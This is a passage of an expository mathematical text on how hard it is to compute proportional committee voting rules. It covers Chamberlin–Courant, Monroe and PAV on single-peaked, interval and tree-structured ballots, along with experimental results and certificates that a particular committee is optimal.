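With one seat per vertex and one per edge, every voter could have their first choice. The committee has $h(h-1)/2$ fewer seats, which is the number of edges in a clique of $h$ vertices. That many edge candidates therefore go without a seat, and their voters need the edge's two endpoints on the committee. Replacing a vertex's dummy with the vertex's candidate takes no extra seat, but it gives the vertex's voter their second choice, which adds 1 to the misrepresentation. The allowed total misrepresentation is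 $h^2(h-1)$ for the edge voters plus $h$ for the vertex voters. The unelected edges can therefore touch at most $h$ vertices, and $h(h-1)/2$ edges can have all their endpoints among $h$ vertices only if those vertices form a clique.

When the reduction is used to find a triangle, the committee has three seats fewer than the total number of vertices and edges. The committee therefore grows with the graph, but the allowance $R$ stays at 21 however large the graph is. If both $k$ and $R$ are small, Betzler and colleagues have a fixed-parameter method. It picks a voter, tries each of their top $R+1$ candidates as the representative, and repeats, which gives at most about $(R+1)^{R+k}$ cases.

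Fixed-parameter tractable methods aren't always practical. Lassota and Sornat give one for Thiele rules that is tractable when the committee size $k$ and the number of approvals per candidate are both small. Its running time bound is a power of 2 whose exponent contains the factor $k!$, which is 3,628,800 for a committee of ten.

### Ballots that fit on a line

Real ballots often follow a pattern, such as a left-to-right ordering in politics. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys such patterns. Economists studied them first, because they rule out paradoxes, and computer scientists now use them to find computationally easy cases. Three of these patterns matter here.

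- Rankings are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be put in one order, the axis, such that every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favorite, in either direction.
- Approval ballots are *candidate-interval* if the candidates can be put in an order in which each voter approves a consecutive stretch of them. This is the approval version of single-peakedness.
- Approval ballots are *voter-interval* if the voters can be put in an order, for example by age or income, in which each candidate's supporters are consecutive.

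Neither of our running examples fits the last two definitions. In Example A, the two-name ballots make $c_1$ and $c_2$ each a neighbor of both $c_3$ and $c_4$, so the four candidates form a circle.

Finding a winning Chamberlin–Courant committee becomes easy when voters' utilities are single-peaked on a common axis. We can choose the members from left to right. If $c_i$ is the latest member and we add $c_j$ further to the right, a voter who prefers an earlier member to $c_i$ gains nothing, because their favorite candidate lies to the left of $c_i$ and they like $c_j$ no more than $c_i$. The gain from $c_j$ therefore depends only on $c_i$, and finding the best committee is like finding the best route along the axis with exactly $k$ stops.

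Betzler and colleagues turned this into a method with about $nm^2$ steps. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* reduces the number of steps to slightly more than $nm$. Little further improvement is possible in general, because a program has to read the utility table, which has $nm$ entries.

Single-peaked preferences help less with computing Monroe's rule. Betzler and colleagues compute it in polynomial time when approval ballots are single-peaked, but it stays NP-hard even for single-peaked voters if they can score candidates with arbitrary whole numbers. They left the case of Borda utilities open.

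It is less clear how often real rankings are single-peaked. Betzler and colleagues cite the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who had data on 87 real elections with ranked ballots and claimed that most were single-peaked. But under the strict definition, only the two candidates at the ends of the axis can be anyone's last choice, so an election is not single-peaked if three voters have three different last choices. For a given axis with ten candidates, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked, so in an election with thousands of voters, somebody will probably submit one of the others.

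Some methods still work when ballots are only nearly single-peaked. Suppose the ballots become single-peaked once we remove $d$ candidates, perhaps new politicians whom voters can't yet place. We can try each of the $2^d$ ways of deciding which of them win seats and solve the rest of the election on the axis. With ten such candidates, this means solving 1,024 easy elections. *Near-Tight Algorithms* shows that this also works for Thiele rules, and proves that no method for Chamberlin–Courant can improve on the base 2, assuming a strong form of the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI's method refutes both the strong form and the ordinary one, so a faster way to count such elections may exist, though the refutation doesn't provide one.

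### A forecast that failed twice

In 2015 Edith Elkind and Martin Lackner conjectured that PAV is NP-hard on candidate-interval ballots and on voter-interval ballots. Both conjectures were disproved in 2026.

Dominik Peters refuted the first half with a linear program in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity*. The program lets candidates win fractions of a seat, as in the approximation method for Thiele rules, so its best solution might not be a real committee. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the region of allowed solutions. If every square block of the constraint table has determinant $-1$, 0 or 1, a property called total unimodularity, then all corners have whole-number coordinates. A table of zeros and ones has this property if the ones in each row are consecutive. On candidate-interval ballots, the ones are consecutive in each voter's row, and the row for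 the committee size consists entirely of ones. The software therefore returns a committee with no fractions for every Thiele rule.

The argument breaks down for voter intervals, where the ones are consecutive in each column instead. Adding the committee-size row then destroys total unimodularity. In the smallest example, three voters all approve $a$, and each also approves one candidate of their own, $b$, $c$ or $d$. With the candidates in the order $b, c, d, a$ and the committee-size row at the bottom, the table has the determinant

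$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = -2.$$

With two seats, the program has a corner at which every candidate gets half a seat. Peters's proof therefore doesn't apply, though this doesn't show that PAV is hard on such ballots. The question stayed open until the spring of 2026, when two groups independently found polynomial-time methods.

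Avramidis and colleagues use the same linear program and repair its solution. They rely on the dominance relation from the section on Thiele rules, in which the dominating candidate has all of the other's supporters and more. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Solve the linear program, possibly with fractional seats.
2. While some candidate with less than a full seat dominates a candidate with a positive share, move as much of that share as possible to the dominating candidate.
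3. Elect everyone who now has a full seat and drop everyone who has nothing.
4. Solve the small election among the remaining candidates, with each voter's weights starting after the members he or she already has.

Step 2 can't lower the score, since every voter who loses a share gets it back from the dominating candidate. After it, no remaining candidate dominates another. If we sort the remaining candidates by their first supporter, their last supporters are in the same order, because otherwise one candidate's stretch of voters would contain another's. Each voter approves the candidates whose stretch has begun and not yet ended at that voter, and these are consecutive in the list. So the remaining ballots are candidate-interval, and Peters's method solves step 4 without fractions.

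For example, take the three voters above, add a candidate $e$ whom all three approve, and use Chamberlin–Courant with three seats. The program may return a full seat for $e$ and half a seat for each of the others, which is optimal because it has the maximum score of 3. Candidate $a$ dominates $b$, so $b$'s half seat moves to $a$, giving $a$ a full seat. Candidates $c$ and $d$ still have half a seat each, neither dominates the other, and one seat is left. Each voter already has two approved members, so either choice is optimal.

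PAV does not need this repair. Avramidis and colleagues prove that when the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, every optimal corner of the program is a committee, so standard software solves PAV on voter-interval ballots directly. Their method also covers elections in which each voter and each candidate has an interval on a line, and voters approve the candidates whose intervals overlap their own. An example is a vote on projects along a river, each useful for certain kilometers.

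### Paying a price for each seat

Manurangsi and Sornat found a different method, which replaces the committee-size row with a penalty for each elected candidate. Without that row, the program's corners have whole-number coordinates again, so the best committee for any penalty is easy to find. A higher penalty leads to a smaller committee, and the method adjusts the penalty until the committee has $k$ members.

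In general, this can fail because sometimes no price per seat produces a committee of the right size. Take nine voters in three groups of three. Each group supports its own candidate ($t_1$, $t_2$ or $t_3$), and two voters in every group also support candidate $b$. Under Chamberlin–Courant, the best score is 6 with one seat ($b$), 7 with two, and 9 with three, so the second seat adds 1 point and the third adds 2. Three members are better than two at any price below 2, and one member is better than two at any price above 1, so no price makes two seats the best choice.

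Manurangsi and Sornat prove that on voter-interval ballots, each additional seat adds at most as much to the best score as the one before. Their proof mixes the members of the best committees of size $k-1$ and $k+1$. In the simple case where the two committees share no members, they have $2k$ candidates in total, each supported by a consecutive stretch of voters.

- Sort the $2k$ starting points of these stretches, and separately the $2k$ end points. Pair the first start with the first end, the second with the second, and so on. The new stretches cover every voter as often as the old ones did.
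- Deal the new stretches alternately to two committees of $k$. The stretches that cover a given voter are consecutive in the list, so the voter gets almost the same number from each committee, with a difference of at most 1.
- When weights never rise, an even split gives a voter the highest total over the two committees. One of the new committees therefore scores at least the average of the two old ones.
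- Exchange end points back, two stretches at a time, until the stretches belong to real candidates again. This can be done without any voter losing an approved member.

The same mixing step produces a committee of the right size when, at the decisive price, a smaller and a larger committee are tied.

The proof idea came from Google's Gemini. Its first proposal, based on network flows, was wrong. When Manurangsi and Sornat pointed this out, it suggested charging a price per seat but could not prove that this works. They then restated the missing step as a self-contained problem, and Gemini Deep Think proved it in its first answer, except for a detail about members who belong to both committees.

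### The boundary between easy and hard ballots

Lassota and Sornat's method handles elections in which each candidate has at most two approvals. With three approvals per candidate, PAV and Chamberlin–Courant are NP-hard, even if each voter approves exactly two candidates. Short ballots alone therefore don't make these rules easy to compute, but the rules become easy if the ballots are also voter-interval.

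All Thiele rules remain easy to compute when the candidates are arranged on a circle instead of a line and every voter approves a consecutive stretch of the circle. Example A has this form, with the candidates in the order $c_1, c_3, c_2, c_4$. Example B does not, because $c_1$ would need three neighbors.

The rules become hard on trees. Avramidis and colleagues prove this for Chamberlin–Courant when each candidate sits at a point of a tree and each voter approves a connected part of it. Their proof uses a star, with a candidate $z$ at the center and one branch for each set in a covering problem. A voter who approves candidates on two branches must also approve $z$, so $z$ alone could represent all of these voters. To make $z$ a bad choice, the proof adds extra voters to every branch, at least as many as there are elements, who approve only that branch's candidate. With six extra voters per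 branch, Example A becomes an election with 30 voters in which $\{c_1, c_2\}$ scores 18, $\{c_1, c_3\}$ scores 17, and $\{z, c_1\}$ scores 12.

A looser definition lets the center of the star stay empty. Every approval election fits this definition, because each voter can take the center and any set of branches. The definition therefore restricts nothing, and problems are as hard on these trees as they are in general.

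| Pattern of the approval ballots | Thiele rules other than top-k |
|---|---|
| At most two approvals per candidate | Easy (2026) |
| Three approvals per candidate, two per voter | NP-hard for PAV and Chamberlin–Courant |
| Candidate intervals, on a line or a circle | Easy |
| Voter intervals | Easy (2026) |
| Connected parts of a tree | NP-hard for Chamberlin–Courant |

### Experiments with Monroe and Chamberlin–Courant

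For ballots without an exact pattern, the evidence comes from experiments. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018) reported an early set, first published in 2013, in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice*. They used real preferences about sushi, films, university courses and figure skaters, and three kinds of random ballots. Where people had ranked only some of the options, a program filled in the rest from similar voters' rankings. Almost all the tests used Borda utilities.

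The small tests compared the scores of fast methods with the best possible score, computed with an integer program. Most of these elections had 100 voters, ten candidates and either three or six seats, with 500 elections for each data set and committee size. The table gives each method's average share of the best score with three seats, as a range over the eight data sets. The last column gives the time for a large election from the film data, with 10,000 voters, 100 candidates and 30 seats.

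| Rule | Method | Share of the best score | Seconds for the large election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe | Pick one member at a time, together with the voters who like them most | 0.94–0.99 | 2.8 |
| Monroe | The same, then reassign all voters optimally | 0.99–1.00 | 9.5 |
| Monroe | The same, but keep the 15 best partial committees at each step | about 1.00 | 299 |
| Monroe | Add the candidate who raises the score most | 0.99–1.00 | 5,313 |
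| Monroe | Best of 100 random committees | 0.94–0.99 | 830 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Add the candidate who raises the score most | 0.99–1.00 | 0.4 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | The same, but keep the 15 best partial committees | 1.00 | 19 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Best of 100 random committees | 0.99–1.00 | 0.45 |

The results look excellent, but the small elections were easy. Ten candidates form only 120 committees of three, so a hundred random draws cover more than half of them, and a program could have tried them all. Borda utilities are also the easier case, because Chamberlin–Courant has an approximation scheme for them but, unless P = NP, none for approval ballots. The experiments did not test approval ballots. The closest data came from students who named three favorite courses without ranking them and then ranked the other three.

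Skowron and colleagues could not compute the optimum for larger elections, so they compared the results with an ideal in which every voter gets their first choice, which may be impossible. With 1,000 voters, 100 candidates and 50 seats on the film data, the best Monroe method reached 92.5% of this ideal, and it may have come closer to the true optimum. In the small elections with purely random rankings and three seats, the same method found nearly optimal committees that reached only 85% of the ideal. The number of voters made almost no difference to the quality.

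The exact method did much worse. Skowron and colleagues ran the integer program on a modest computer with GLPK, a free solver. For Monroe's rule with nine seats, 30 candidates and 100 voters, some runs had not finished after an hour. With 200 voters, none finished within a day. There are only 14.3 million committees of nine among 30 candidates, so a program that took a millisecond to find the best balanced assignment for each could try them all in four hours. The failure was therefore due more to the solver and the way the program was written than to the difficulty of the election. Commercial solvers are much faster than GLPK, and computers have improved, so the timings are of historical interest.

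### Proving that a particular committee won

A fast method that usually finds the best committee doesn't give the office a proof that the committee is best. In general, no short proof exists (see the section on checking a given committee), but in a particular election the linear program can often provide one. Its optimum takes polynomial time to compute and is at least as high as every committee's score, so if a committee's score equals the optimum, no other committee can score higher.

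In Example B, the optimum of the program under Chamberlin–Courant is 5.5. Scores are whole numbers, so no committee can score more than 5, and any committee with 5 points is a winner. Under PAV the optimum of the program is 5.75. With two seats, all PAV scores are multiples of one half, so any committee with 5.5 points is a winner. An election office could publish the ballots, the committee and the bound, and anyone with a computer could check them.

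This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems. If the bound matched the best score in every election, P would equal NP. When the bound is higher than the best committee's score, exact solvers have to split the problem into cases, such as one where a certain candidate wins and one where that candidate loses, and compute a bound for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and we can't infer from a worst-case theorem how often that happens.

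### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

If a voting rule is NP-hard to compute and P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method fails on some elections. The hardness proof doesn't show how common those elections are, and it doesn't apply to elections of any particular size. A rule can be NP-hard even if every election held so far with 460 seats and 6,000 candidates would be easy to count.

The reduction from X3C produces only three voters per seat, but a hard election can have as many voters per seat as a parliamentary election, because copying every voter the same number of times doesn't change the winners. For example, if we replace each of the six voters in Example A with a thousand identical ones, all the scores grow by a factor of a thousand and the winners stay the same.

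The number of different ballots matters more than the number of voters. Under Chamberlin–Courant, voters with identical ballots always have the same best representative, so the method for few voters also works for many voters with few different ballots. If everyone copies one of eight party lists, there are at most 4,140 ways to group the lists, however many people vote. Thiele rules also become easier, because two candidates who appear on exactly the same lists are interchangeable, and only the number elected from each type matters. These methods don't help when voters make up their own minds about a hundred candidates, because there are then too many different ballots.

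Procaccia and colleagues count even rare intractable elections against a rule, even if most elections are easy to compute. They say their theorem strongly suggests that Monroe's rule and Chamberlin–Courant can't be used for large assemblies, though they expected that integer program solvers could be reasonably efficient on average. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko concluded from their experiments that approximations of the two rules are usable in practice. These conclusions are compatible because Procaccia and colleagues require exact results that always arrive on time, while Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko accept committees that are nearly the best.

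Whether an approximate result is good enough depends on the election. An airline loses very little if its film selection is 99% as good as the best possible one, but a candidate who misses a seat in parliament because the program stopped early has a reason to go to court. For a parliamentary election, the election office would have to know before the vote that it can compute the exact result whatever the ballots turn out to be. It can know this if there are few seats or few candidates.

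The form of the ballot can also guarantee the pattern. Suppose a group chooses five meeting times out of a hundred, and each member marks one continuous period when they are free. Every set of ballots is then candidate-interval, so the linear program computes PAV exactly and quickly. If members could mark any times, one person with a free morning and a free evening might be enough to break the pattern.
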